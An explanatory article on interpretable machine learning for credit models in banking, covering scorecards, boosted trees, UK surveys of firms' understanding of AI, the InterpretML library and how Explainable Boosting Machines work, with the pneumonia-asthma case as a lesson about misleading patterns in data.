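# Interpretable machine learning tools for high-stakes models in banking

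## What does it mean for a bank to understand its model?

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets credit, which card payments look like fraud, and how much risk a portfolio of loans carries. A credit model takes a lender's records on an applicant and returns a number, usually the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay) within a year or so. For decades, these models were simple enough for a person to read on a sheet of paper. Many newer ones add up thousands of small rules, too many for anyone to follow. In the field of interpretable machine learning, some researchers build accurate models that people can still read, and others build tools that describe the unreadable ones. InterpretML, an open-source library from Microsoft, contains both.

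### From points to trees

A hypothetical applicant is using 90% of their card limit, missed a payment four months ago and earns 45,000 a year. Each of these facts is the value of a feature, which is one input column of the model. Real credit models can have dozens or hundreds of features, but three are enough for this example. The lender declines anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 20%.

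The traditional credit model is the scorecard, a table that assigns points to an applicant's characteristics. For example, an applicant who moved house within the past year might get 0 points, and one who has lived at the same address for more than five years might get 20. The lender adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off, which a clerk can do by hand. The points are typically a rescaling of a logistic regression's output.

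Logistic regression works on log-odds. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of zero. The model multiplies each feature's value by a fixed coefficient and adds the results to a starting value:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

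Here the x's are the applicant's feature values and the b's are the starting value and the coefficients. The software picks the b's that make the defaults and repayments in the lender's past records as probable as possible. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)) converts the log-odds, L, back to a probability.

The model adds effects in log-odds rather than probabilities so that each feature can have its own fixed effect and the total always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds always doubles the odds, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. It raises an applicant's probability from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%.

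The model in this example starts from log-odds of −2.2, a default probability of about 10%, before it takes any feature into account. The lender's 20% cut-off corresponds to log-odds of −1.39, so the lender refuses the applicant if heavy card use, the recent missed payment and the income together add more than 0.81. That is about 23 points on a scorecard where every 20 points double the odds. Several methods for explaining a refusal try to account for the same difference, between −2.2 and the applicant's final log-odds.

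A plain logistic regression assumes that each feature has a linear effect on the log-odds. An extra 10,000 of income shifts the log-odds by the same amount at 20,000 as at 200,000, which is unrealistic. The model also doesn't let the effect of one feature depend on another, though heavy card use plausibly matters more for someone who has just missed a payment. Analysts work around these limits by hand. They split income into bands and add a column for people who have both heavy card use and a missed payment. This takes time, and the analyst has to suspect a pattern before looking for it.

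Gradient-boosted trees find such patterns even when no one suspected them. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether card use is above 80% or whether they missed a payment in the past six months, and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by those before it, and adds up their results.

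Suppose the software starts everyone at a 10% chance of default. A borrower who defaulted then has an error of 0.9 (1 − 0.1), and one who repaid has an error of −0.1. The first tree groups borrowers with similar errors. If one group has 100 borrowers and 30 of them defaulted, the group's errors sum to 20. A common version of the method divides that sum by 100 × 0.1 × 0.9, which is 9, and gets 2.2. It then multiplies by a small learning rate, perhaps 0.05, so that no single tree has too much influence. This adds 0.11 to the log-odds of everyone in the group and moves them from 10% to 11%. The software recomputes the errors, fits the next tree, and repeats this for several hundred rounds.

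With 500 trees of eight groups each, the finished model holds 4,000 such numbers, and any applicant's score is the starting value plus 500 of them. A lender that built the model itself could print it all out. But a person reading the printout could not tell how the default probability changes as card use goes from 40% to 90%, because the answer may depend on every other feature.

Lenders put up with this in the hope of better predictions, which they commonly measure by AUC. This is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model scores two defaulters at 30% and 12%, and three people who repaid at 5%, 10% and 15%, it orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83. AUC depends only on order, which is a limitation for a lender with a fixed cut-off. If every predicted probability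 were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but a lender that rejects scores above 20% would start approving people who had previously scored 30%.

Even a small gain can be worth having. A lender with 100,000 loans that refuses as many people as before, but picks them better and so brings its default rate from 4% to 3.8%, avoids 200 defaults. How much accuracy a lender really gains over a well-made readable model is a matter of dispute. The popularity of the trees is not. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Transformers, the design behind large language models, came next at 10%. (Those uses run from IT to insurance, so 32% is not a share of credit models.)

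### Glass boxes and black boxes

A glass-box model, such as a scorecard, has a structure that people can read, so the model is its own explanation. A black-box model is either too complex to read directly or has inner workings that the user cannot see. The boosted trees above are a black box because of their complexity. A simple ten-line scorecard is also a black box to the bank if the supplier will not disclose the points. Mathematics may help the bank understand the trees, but to see the scorecard's points it needs a better contract with the supplier.

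A model labeled "glass-box" can also be too complicated to understand. Anyone can read the coefficients of a logistic regression, but in practice no one can make sense of 400 of them when the features overlap. Additive models, which give each feature its own curve instead of a straight line, are meant to add flexibility without leaving 4,000 separate numbers to interpret.

A black-box model is usually explained post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces an account of the trained model's behaviour. That account can be wrong. For example, a tool might list card use as the main cause of a refusal when the missed payment added more to the log-odds. The loan officer would probably still find the explanation believable, so believability is not evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. This problem hardly arises with a glass-box model, because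 the model itself serves as the explanation.

### Three kinds of understanding

For a bank, understanding its model may mean knowing how the model behaves as a whole. Someone with this knowledge can say how the default probability changes as card use rises from zero to the limit, which features matter most across all applicants, and where the model behaves oddly, such as by treating an income of 45,000 as riskier than one of 40,000.

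Or they may mean knowing why the model reached its decision in one case. For the invented applicant, that means knowing how much each of the three features contributed to a total above or below −1.39. This requires much less, because someone can explain a single refusal without knowing how the model would treat the next applicant.

Understanding a model also includes knowing whether its patterns hold in the world. Suppose a lender's records show that applicants with no income on file default less often than others, because branch staff skipped the income question for customers they had known for years. A scorecard fitted to those records would award points for a blank income field. Anyone could read that line of the scorecard and use it to explain a particular approval, but the pattern would collapse once the lender moved its applications online and strangers began to leave the field blank.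 To foresee this, the bank would need to know about the habit of its branch staff, which the scorecard doesn't show.

The same problem arises when an applicant asks what to change. Paying a credit card balance down from 90% of the limit to 30% may well lower the model's output, but whether it makes the applicant more likely to repay depends on where the money came from. If it came from a new loan from another lender, card use would fall but total debt would stay the same.

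A developer needs to see how the model behaves overall to find problems like the blank income field, and needs to know enough about lending to recognise them as mistakes. A validator, who challenges the model within the bank and judges whether it is fit for its use, needs all of that and also evidence from data the developer never used. A loan officer, who works on one file at a time, needs a reason for the applicant's score and some sense of what the model's data leaves out, such as the fact that a missed payment was the bank's own error. A supervisor (the public authority that oversees the bank) seldom cares about a single loan. It has more reason to worry about a model going wrong on a hundred thousand loans in the same month, and about whether anyone at the bank would notice.

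The applicant needs a true reason, in terms they can act on or dispute. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of an FCA report on good and bad practice, describes a different emphasis. The FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail. It wants consumers to understand when a firm is using AI, what role the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong, and it criticises technical explanations that consumers cannot follow. This is sensible, but a refused applicant could know all of this and still not know why they were refused. US law requires the lender to give reasons.

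### What institutions report about themselves

In a 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the FCA asked financial firms to describe their understanding of the AI technologies in their operations, whether developed in-house or bought. Of the 118 firms that responded, 50 were UK banks, and the next largest groups were insurers and international banks. About 100 of the 118 used AI or planned to within three years. Among these, 46% reported only "partial understanding" and 34% reported "complete understanding". The Bank attributes the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which made up a third of all reported uses.

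These are self-assessments, and the question covers a firm's fraud filters, chatbots and credit models together. The question also doesn't distinguish between kinds of understanding. A firm that answered "complete" might have meant that it understood the whole model, that it could explain a single case, or that it knew the pattern the model found was real.

In the same survey, 81% of the firms already using AI employed some explainability method. The most common were feature importance, a general ranking of features (72%), and Shapley additive explanations, which divide a prediction among its features (64%). Roughly 70 firms therefore had explanation tools, and roughly 35 claimed complete understanding. This means that at least 35 or so firms had the tools but did not think they fully understood the AI they were using.

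The Bank and the FCA published a newer edition of their survey on 26 October 2026, with 196 respondents. Participation was voluntary, as Berchem (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* while the survey was open, and firms with unflattering answers may not have taken part. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, and the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024.

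Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee systems they had developed themselves. Only 24% did so for third-party systems, where most relied instead on the vendor's assurances and contractual protections. The 77% can't be compared with the 34% from 2024 to show progress, because the questions differ. Generative AI also made up 56% of the reported systems, so the typical system behind these answers may be a writing assistant rather than a credit model.

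The distinction between systems that firms build and those they buy does carry over to credit. Third parties supplied 39% of all reported systems but 53% of those that firms rated highly material, meaning the ones with the most at stake. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts for these. Better explanation software would be of limited help, because some of the most useful methods need access to the model's internals, which a customer may not have.

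*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, which concerns banks' willingness to use AI more than their understanding of it. In the survey, 63% of respondents were prepared to accept a black-box model, whose decisions they could barely see into or not at all, if it beat an explainable one on performance, returns or liquidity. The better performance was a premise of the question, so the answers are not evidence that black boxes perform better. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, produced the survey with the research firm FT Longitude. The two vendors have an interest in its main message, that banks' governance of AI lags behind their use of it. But the willingness is probably real, since it is hard to see what either vendor would gain by inflating the 63%, and 299 of the 300 banks already used AI of some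 kind in credit and risk decisions.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at meetings with regulated firms in late 2025 argued that the traditional approach to validation would not survive the spread of generative and agentic AI. In their view, understanding how inputs map to outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective, and firms should rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. This argument is fairly strong for a chatbot, because a bad answer can show up within minutes. In credit, however, a default can take a year or more to appear, and a lender observes repayment only among the applicants it accepted. If it refuses an applicant who is using 90% of a card limit, it will never learn from its own loan records whether that person would have repaid.

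## What does InterpretML contain?

InterpretML is a free Python package created at Microsoft by Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins, Paul Koch and Rich Caruana. It contains tools for fitting readable ("glass-box") models and methods for explaining unreadable ("black-box") ones. The package still has this layout, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues described in *InterpretML* (2019).

InterpretML's code has an MIT licence, so a bank may use it, change it and build it into its own systems for free. The bank's staff can also read every line. But the licence provides no warranty. Most UK firms rely on vendors' assurances for the AI they buy. InterpretML has no vendor to give any, so the bank has to do its own testing.

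Nori and colleagues set out four design principles for InterpretML. Users should be able to compare methods easily, so every method has the same few commands and the same display. The package should "stay true to the source", which means reusing a method's original code where possible. It should work with the tools that Python analysts already have, such as scikit-learn, the standard library for fitting models. Users should also be able to use one part without the rest, so that a bank can compute explanations on a server without graphics software.

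Much of InterpretML is a shared interface to software developed by others. The main exception is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model with extra terms for some pairs of features. The 2019 release contained the first implementation of the EBM.

### From a table of loans to an explanation

An analyst starts with a table of past loans, with one row per borrower, a column for each feature and a column recording who defaulted. InterpretML's tutorial, *Getting Started*, uses census data on income instead and holds back a fifth of the rows for testing. Fitting an EBM to the rest takes two lines of code.

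The command `explain_global` describes the fitted model as a whole, and `show` draws the result. The analyst first sees a ranking of the features, then picks one from a menu to see its graph. The graph for card use, for example, shows how its contribution to the log-odds changes as use rises from zero to the limit. A histogram under the graph shows the number of borrowers at each level. If only 40 borrowers went above 95% of their limit, the analyst has reason to distrust the right-hand end of the curve.

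The command `explain_local` explains single cases. Suppose the lender fits an EBM and runs it on the invented applicant. The chart shows one bar for each term of the model:

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.2 |
| Card use | +0.8 |
| Missed payment | +0.5 |
| Card use and missed payment together | +0.2 |
| Income | −0.1 |
| **Total** | **−0.8** |

Log-odds of −0.8 correspond to a default probability of 31%, so the lender refuses the loan. The bars show the numbers the model added up to calculate the log-odds.

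To explain a black box, such as a set of boosted trees, the analyst gives one of the explainers either the model or a function that returns its predictions. The general-purpose explainers need only the function, so a bank can use them on a supplier's model that it can query but not inspect. Some of them need thousands of queries, which gets expensive if the supplier charges for each one.

If the analyst passes several explanations to `show`, a dashboard opens that shows them together. According to InterpretML's *Visualizations*, the dashboard needs a small web server on the analyst's machine. Cloud notebooks often don't allow this, and the analyst must then view explanations one at a time. Some bank staff on locked-down systems may not be able to open the dashboard at all.

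InterpretML's charts can look alike but measure different things. The global chart for a logistic regression shows the coefficients, which depend on the units. If an extra 10,000 of income lowers the log-odds by 0.1, the coefficient is −0.00001 per unit of currency, and its bar is too short to see. If the analyst records income in tens of thousands, the same effect has a coefficient of −0.1. An EBM's chart ranks features by the average size of their contributions, which doesn't change with the units. Someone comparing the two charts could easily conclude that only the EBM uses income.

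### The models and the explainers

| Method | Type | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Glass-box model | What does each feature, or pair of features, add to the score at each value? |
| Automatic Piecewise Linear Regression (APLR) | Glass-box model | Where does a feature's effect start, stop or change slope? |
| Linear and logistic regression | Glass-box model | How much does the score change for one more unit of a feature? |
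| Decision tree | Glass-box model | Which yes-or-no answers put this applicant in their group? |
| Rule list | Glass-box model | Which if-then rules apply to this applicant? |
| SHAP | Black-box explainer | How much did each feature move this prediction away from a typical one? |
| LIME | Black-box explainer | Which simple model behaves like the black box for cases near this one? |
| Partial dependence | Black-box explainer | How does the average prediction change as one feature varies? |
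| Morris sensitivity analysis | Black-box explainer | Which features change the output most when they vary? |

SHAP and LIME explain single predictions here, while partial dependence and Morris describe the whole model. The glass-box models do both.

APLR is a newer addition to the package, which has included charts for it since August 2024. It builds each feature's effect from straight line segments. For example, card use might have no effect up to 50% of the limit, then add 0.02 to the log-odds for every further percentage point, which gives the applicant the same 0.8 as the EBM's curve. InterpretML's *Automatic Piecewise Linear Regression (APLR)* describes the implementation as a light wrapper around a separate package.

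According to InterpretML's *Releases*, the developers removed the rule list from the documentation in March 2024 because skope-rules, the package behind it, no longer seemed to have active maintainers. The project's summary of its contents, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *interpret*, still includes the rule list. A bank that had put a rule list into production would have had to maintain skope-rules itself or replace the model.

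InterpretML's documentation also lists one "greybox" method, ShapTree, which is a version of SHAP that uses the structure of a tree-based model and so needs access to the model. A separate extension, Interpret-Community, adds a "mimic" explainer, which trains a readable model to imitate the black box and then explains the readable model.

### What has changed since 2019

The package is still in active development. On the *interpret-core* page of piwheels, an archive of Python packages, the earliest release listed is from 18 September 2019 and the newest, version 0.7.8, is from 17 March 2026. (The page was last updated in May 2026.) Version 0.7.7, released three days before version 0.7.8, made EBMs faster at scoring single cases, according to NewReleases' *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026). This helps lenders that score applications one at a time.

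The default EBM has changed a lot over these years. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret* shows that the default model had no pair terms until January 2021, when the developers set the default to ten. A default model from 2020 would therefore have had no separate bar for the combination of card use and a missed payment. The maximum number of training rounds rose from 5,000 to 25,000 in March 2024 and to 50,000 in June 2025. The same two lines of code, run on the same data, can produce a different model in a newer version. To reproduce a refusal from three years ago, a bank needs the saved model, or at least a record of the version and every setting.

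Since November 2022, users have also been able to add terms that depend on three or more features, but they have to choose these terms themselves. The developers warn that a model with these terms loses its exact global explanation, though the explanation of each prediction remains exact.

Lenders often want a curve to be monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls. Suppose the EBM's curve for card use gives 0.5 at 60% of the limit, 0.7 at 70% and 0.6 at 80%. Someone at 70% could improve their score by borrowing more. The dip is probably noise and would be hard to defend to a customer. The `monotonize` command corrects the curve after fitting. The developers recommend doing this with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. If the same number of borrowers sit at each level, it averages the two values that are out of order and returns 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65.

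Since March 2024 users have also been able to impose the constraint during training, but the developers still prefer to repair the curve afterwards. One of them explained in a GitHub discussion that when features are correlated, a model constrained on just one of them during training can learn the same effect through the others. Suppose the lender's model also uses the card balance in currency. If the curve for card use may not dip at 80%, training can move the dip into the curve for the balance. The card-use graph then looks right, but borrowing more still improves the score. Repairing the curve afterwards also has a drawback, because the other terms were fitted with the dip in place and don't change, so the analyst should test the model's accuracy again.

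Other commands remove a term or shrink its effect. In 2022, Wang, Kale, Nori, Caruana and colleagues described GAM Changer, a separate editor that lets people make such changes directly on the graphs, without writing code. This could suit a credit officer who knows that a curve is wrong but doesn't program.

An analyst can also combine several EBMs into one. InterpretML's *Merging EBMs* fits three models to different random parts of the same data, then merges them into one model with the same kinds of graphs. A banking group could use this if its lenders in three countries are not allowed to pool their customers' records but collect the same features. The group would still have to test the merged model in each country, because a blend of three curves may not fit any of the countries well.

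The package has included privacy-preserving EBMs since July 2021. They add random noise during training to provide differential privacy, a limit on how much any one person's record can influence the finished model. For any set S of possible models, the guarantee is:

P(model in S, with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without it) + δ

The project's example uses ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. With these settings, including one borrower's record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most about 2.7 times what it would be without that record, plus 0.00001. Someone who studies the published graphs can therefore learn little about whether a particular borrower was in the data.

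The noise can also distort the curves. In *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021) report "surprisingly little accuracy loss" and point out that users can correct the errors by editing the model without weakening the privacy guarantee. This holds as long as the editor doesn't use the private records to decide what to change.

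### Other libraries

A bank that already runs boosted trees and only wants to divide each score among the features can use the shap package directly, since InterpretML calls the same code. The shap developers actively maintain the package and released version 0.52.0 on 28 May 2026, according to SHAP's *Release notes*. However, shap does not provide a readable model to replace the trees.

InterpretML works on tables and, according to its *What the FAQ*, doesn't support images or text. For a neural network that reads the messages attached to payments, a bank could use Captum, Meta's library for PyTorch models. Captum can estimate how much each word, pixel or internal part of a network contributed to an output.

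InterpretML's documentation lists no method for finding counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the decision to be different. A refused applicant may care more about this than about how the score breaks down. DiCE, which began at Microsoft Research, specialises in counterfactual explanations and offers several alternatives at once, such as much lower card use on its own, or slightly lower card use and a longer time since the missed payment. Alibi, from the software company Seldon, finds both counterfactual explanations and "anchors", which are rules that almost always lead to the same decision whatever the other features are. For the invented applicant, the rule might be card use above 85% and a missed payment within six months.

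IBM's AIX360 has a wider mix of methods than InterpretML, including rule-based models and explanations by example. In IBM's credit approval tutorial, a data scientist gets a readable model, the customer learns which changes would have helped their application, and a loan officer sees similar past applicants, which the officer may well find more useful than a chart of log-odds.

PiML is the closest of these libraries to the work of a bank's validators. Agus Sudjianto, who ran model risk at Wells Fargo, built it with colleagues, and MoDeVa is its successor. PiML's models include EBMs, as SelfExplainML's *Explainable Boosting Machines* shows, so a bank that chooses it still gets InterpretML's main method. PiML adds tests for finding groups of borrowers for whom the finished model's predictions are unusually bad, and for measuring how far the predictions move when the inputs change slightly or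 the mix of applicants shifts. PiML seems to me the stronger package for a validator, while InterpretML is simpler for someone who mainly wants to build and read an EBM.

### What the package leaves to the bank

InterpretML's home page suggests using the package to validate a model before deployment and audit it afterwards. The package can help with both, but its documented performance charts for yes-or-no outcomes are the ROC curve (whose area is the AUC) and the precision-recall curve, which depend only on how the model ranks people. These charts can't show whether the predicted probabilities are too low, so the bank has to use other tools to compare predicted with actual default rates.

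The package draws histograms of the data but doesn't check whether the data is right. An EBM can treat missing values as a separate category, so an analyst might notice that blank incomes lower the score, but the graph would not show that branch staff had skipped the question for customers they knew. The package also doesn't provide p-values for the terms of an EBM, so an analyst has only the error bars on the graphs to help judge whether a small effect could be due to chance.

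Causal questions, such as whether paying off the card would make the applicant more likely to repay the loan, are also outside its scope.

The package also does not handle approval of edits. One line of code can flatten the curve for card use and change the decision for thousands of applicants, so the bank needs its own procedure for recording who made the edit, why, and who approved it.

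## How does an Explainable Boosting Machine work, and what can its graphs show?

An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a kind of generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM adds up one separate function of each feature. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s. Logistic regression is the special case in which every function is a straight line. An EBM lets the functions take almost any shape, and it also adds some functions of two features at once:

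g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

For a lender, y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if they repay, so E[y], the expected value of y for a borrower with given features, is the probability of default. The link function, g, converts that probability to the scale on which the model adds its terms. For default models, that scale is usually the log-odds. In a model of money amounts, such as the loss on a defaulted loan, g can leave the expected value unchanged.

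On the right, β₀ is the starting value, or intercept, and x_j is the borrower's value for feature j, such as 90% for card use. The shape function f_j turns that value into a contribution to the log-odds, and the first Σ adds up these contributions over all features. The interaction term f_ij depends on features i and j jointly, and the second Σ adds up these terms only for the pairs that the software or the analyst has selected.

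The graph of f_j is a curve, and the graph of f_ij is a heat map, a grid whose colours show the contributions. A function of three features is much harder to draw, which is a good reason to stop at pairs.

### From loan records to curves

Older GAMs mostly used splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. An EBM uses boosted trees instead. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) says that the trees capture fine detail, which helps EBMs predict better than traditional GAMs.

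The software first sorts the values of each numerical feature into bins. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, used 256 bins with equal numbers of cases. If a lender has 51,200 past loans, each bin for card use holds 200 loans. All loans in a bin get the same contribution from that feature, so the finished curve has steps, as *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out. The curve can look smooth if the steps are small.

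Training begins as in ordinary boosting. Every borrower's prediction starts at the log-odds of the overall default rate, −2.2 in the running example, and the software fits a small tree to the errors. But this tree can split only on card use.

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, used InterpretML version 0.5.0 with a learning rate of 0.01 and let each tree sort cases into at most three groups. At this learning rate, each tree changes predictions only slightly. For example, if a model currently predicts a 10% chance of default for 1,000 borrowers with card use above 80%, and 200 of them defaulted, a tree that puts them in one group adds 0.011 to their log-odds, which raises the predicted chance to 10.1%.

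The software recomputes all the errors and fits the next tree on missed payments alone, then one on income alone. It starts each new round with card use again. Hsiao and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 rounds but stopped if results on held-back data had not improved for 50 rounds.

In ordinary boosting, each tree can use whichever features reduce the error most. An EBM instead cycles through the features in a fixed order, so it uses every feature before it has learned much from any one of them. Each step is so small that the order hardly matters, but training takes longer.

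After 5,000 rounds, the model has 5,000 trees for card use. None of them depends on any other feature, so the software can add them up:

f_card(x) = 0.01 × (h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₅₀₀₀(x))

Here h₁(x) is the number that the first card-use tree assigns to a borrower with card use x. The result is a lookup table with one number for each bin, so the software can discard the trees. Ordinary boosted trees can't be turned into a separate table for each feature, because a single tree may split borrowers by card use and then by income.

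The software repeats the process on many resampled versions of the data, called bags, and averages the curves to reduce the effect of quirks in any one sample. Nori and colleagues recommend 100 bags for the best results, which was more than the package's default when they wrote.

The error bars on the graphs also come from the bags. In the work on pneumonia described below, each bar extends one standard deviation above and below the average of 100 curves. If the contribution at 95% card use averages 1.2 and has a standard deviation of 0.4 across the bags, the bar runs from 0.8 to 1.6. The bar shows how much the curve would move if the lender had drawn a somewhat different sample from the same records. It is not a 95% confidence interval. The bars also don't reflect faults that all the samples share, such as the misleading blanks in the income column, so they can be narrow around a pattern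 that will not last.

### Finding the pairs

With 300 features there are 44,850 possible pairs, and fitting a full heat map to each would take too long. Lou and colleagues therefore devised a shortcut called FAST, which runs after the single-feature curves are complete and uses only the errors that remain.

For card use and missed payments, FAST might cut the first feature at 80% of the limit and the second at six months. This divides the borrowers into four groups. Suppose their average errors are:

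| | Missed payment in past six months | No recent missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Card use above 80%** | +0.06 (1,000 borrowers) | −0.02 (3,000 borrowers) |
| **Card use up to 80%** | −0.06 (1,000 borrowers) | +0.02 (3,000 borrowers) |

The errors in each row and each column average zero, because the curves have already captured what each feature does alone. But people with both problems default more often than the two curves predict. FAST multiplies the size of each group by its squared average error. The sum, 3.6 + 1.2 + 3.6 + 1.2 = 9.6, is how much the total squared error would fall if the model corrected each group by its average error. FAST tries every combination of cuts, uses the largest reduction as the pair's score, and ranks all the pairs. It stores running totals so it doesn't have to reread the data for each cut.

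Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 artificial cases with ten features and 11 true interacting pairs. It ranked ten of the true pairs at the top and missed the other one. It took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the curves, while a more accurate method called Grove took almost a week. FAST did much worse with 100 features, where it needed at least a million cases for an average precision above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means every true pair ranks above every false one. A lender with 300 features and 50,000 loans should therefore expect FAST to miss some real interactions and pick some false ones.

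The software trains heat maps for the top-ranked pairs in the same kind of rotation, while keeping the single-feature curves fixed. False pairs may do little harm at this stage. When Lou and colleagues gave two features a correlation of 0.95, FAST could select a false pair, but its weight shrank quickly as training continued.

Two further adjustments change the explanation without changing any prediction. The first is centring. Adding 3 to the whole card-use curve and subtracting 3 from the starting value would leave every borrower's total the same. To remove this ambiguity, the software shifts each term so that it averages zero over the training data. A contribution of +1.1 then means 1.1 above that term's average for those borrowers. The starting value becomes the model's average log-odds, which is usually a little below the log-odds of the overall default rate, but the example uses −2.2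 for both.

The second adjustment, purification, settles what belongs to a curve and what belongs to a heat map. Suppose a heat map gives 0.4 to borrowers with both heavy card use and a missed payment, and 0 to everyone else. Suppose also that a quarter of borrowers have both problems, a quarter have neither, and a quarter have each problem alone. The model could produce the same totals in this way:

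- It adds 0.1 to the starting value.
- It adds 0.1 for heavy card use and subtracts 0.1 for light use.
- It adds 0.1 for a missed payment and subtracts 0.1 for none.
- The heat map adds 0.1 for both problems or neither, and subtracts 0.1 for exactly one.

Purification produces this version, so the heat map shows only the part of the effect that the two features' separate curves cannot capture. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) explains that without purification, the model could divide the same effect between the curves and the heat map arbitrarily. A borrower with both problems would still get 0.4, but the graphs would show it divided differently.

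WV View's *Interpretable Machine Learning with Explainable Boosting Machine* explains that InterpretML ranks terms by their average absolute contribution. This can give a low rank to a feature that has a large effect on only a few people. If a past bankruptcy adds 2.0 to the log-odds of 1% of borrowers, its average absolute contribution after centring is about 0.04, so it would rank below a feature that raises or lowers every borrower's log-odds by 0.1.

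### The applicant's score

Suppose the lender refits its EBM on newer loans, in which heavy card use and missed payments went with more defaults than before. The contributions are now larger than in the earlier chart. For the invented applicant, whose details haven't changed, the model looks up one number in each table and adds them:

−2.2 + 1.1 (card use) + 0.8 (missed payment) − 0.2 (income) + 0.3 (card use with missed payment) = −0.2

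The default probability is 1/(1 + e^0.2), or about 45%, well above the 20% cut-off, so the lender declines the application. The contribution from card use multiplies the odds of default by e^1.1, or about 3, and the contribution from income reduces them by about 18%.

Anyone with the tables can check this sum or try other values. For example, if the curve gives −0.3 at 30% card use, and the heat map gives −0.1 for that level of use with a recent missed payment, the total would be −2.0, a probability of 12%, and the lender would approve the loan. Card use affects the score through both the curve and the heat map, so readers need to check both.

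The graphs show this arithmetic exactly, but they can include patterns that would be dangerous to act on. The best-known example comes from medicine.

### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learned if-then rules produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

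*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule described a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher than average. If hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to send home, they would have withheld the care that made these patients look safe.

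The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowered the risk. The researchers knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned that no one could see. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see the coefficient and change it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem using the type of additive model that InterpretML now calls an EBM. Their dataset had 46 features and covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) dates the data to 1989. The team trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs of features, and was slightly more accurate than the black-box models they tried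 on the same patients.

The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the term, so that asthma contributes zero, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Because the term is centred to average zero, deleting it has little effect on the overall level of the predictions. But the model would then treat asthma as harmless, which is still wrong. Redrawing the term requires a number from doctors or other data, because these records are a poor guide when so many of the asthma patients received intensive care.

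The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but they present this as something to investigate. In a talk summarised in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says no one had noticed such patterns in the 1990s, because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

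In another graph, the heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range that includes almost all healthy people. No patient in the data had a recorded heart rate in this range. Staff had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

A lender's data could easily contain a misleading pattern like the one for asthma. Suppose staff phone every customer flagged as being in financial difficulty and arrange lower payments. These customers may then default less often than others, and a model trained on the data would predict lower risk for flagged customers. If the lender used that model to decide whom to phone, it would stop phoning the customers who most needed help.

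The pneumonia case is a strong argument for models that people can read, although the harm is hypothetical because no hospital used the neural networks. Noticing the problem also depended on readers knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A feature with a less familiar effect could have had an equally misleading graph that nobody questioned.

### Editing a curve

Ordinary test results are a bad way to judge an edit like this. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so correcting the asthma term should make the model look less accurate on them, and a validator who looked only at the AUC would reject the correction.

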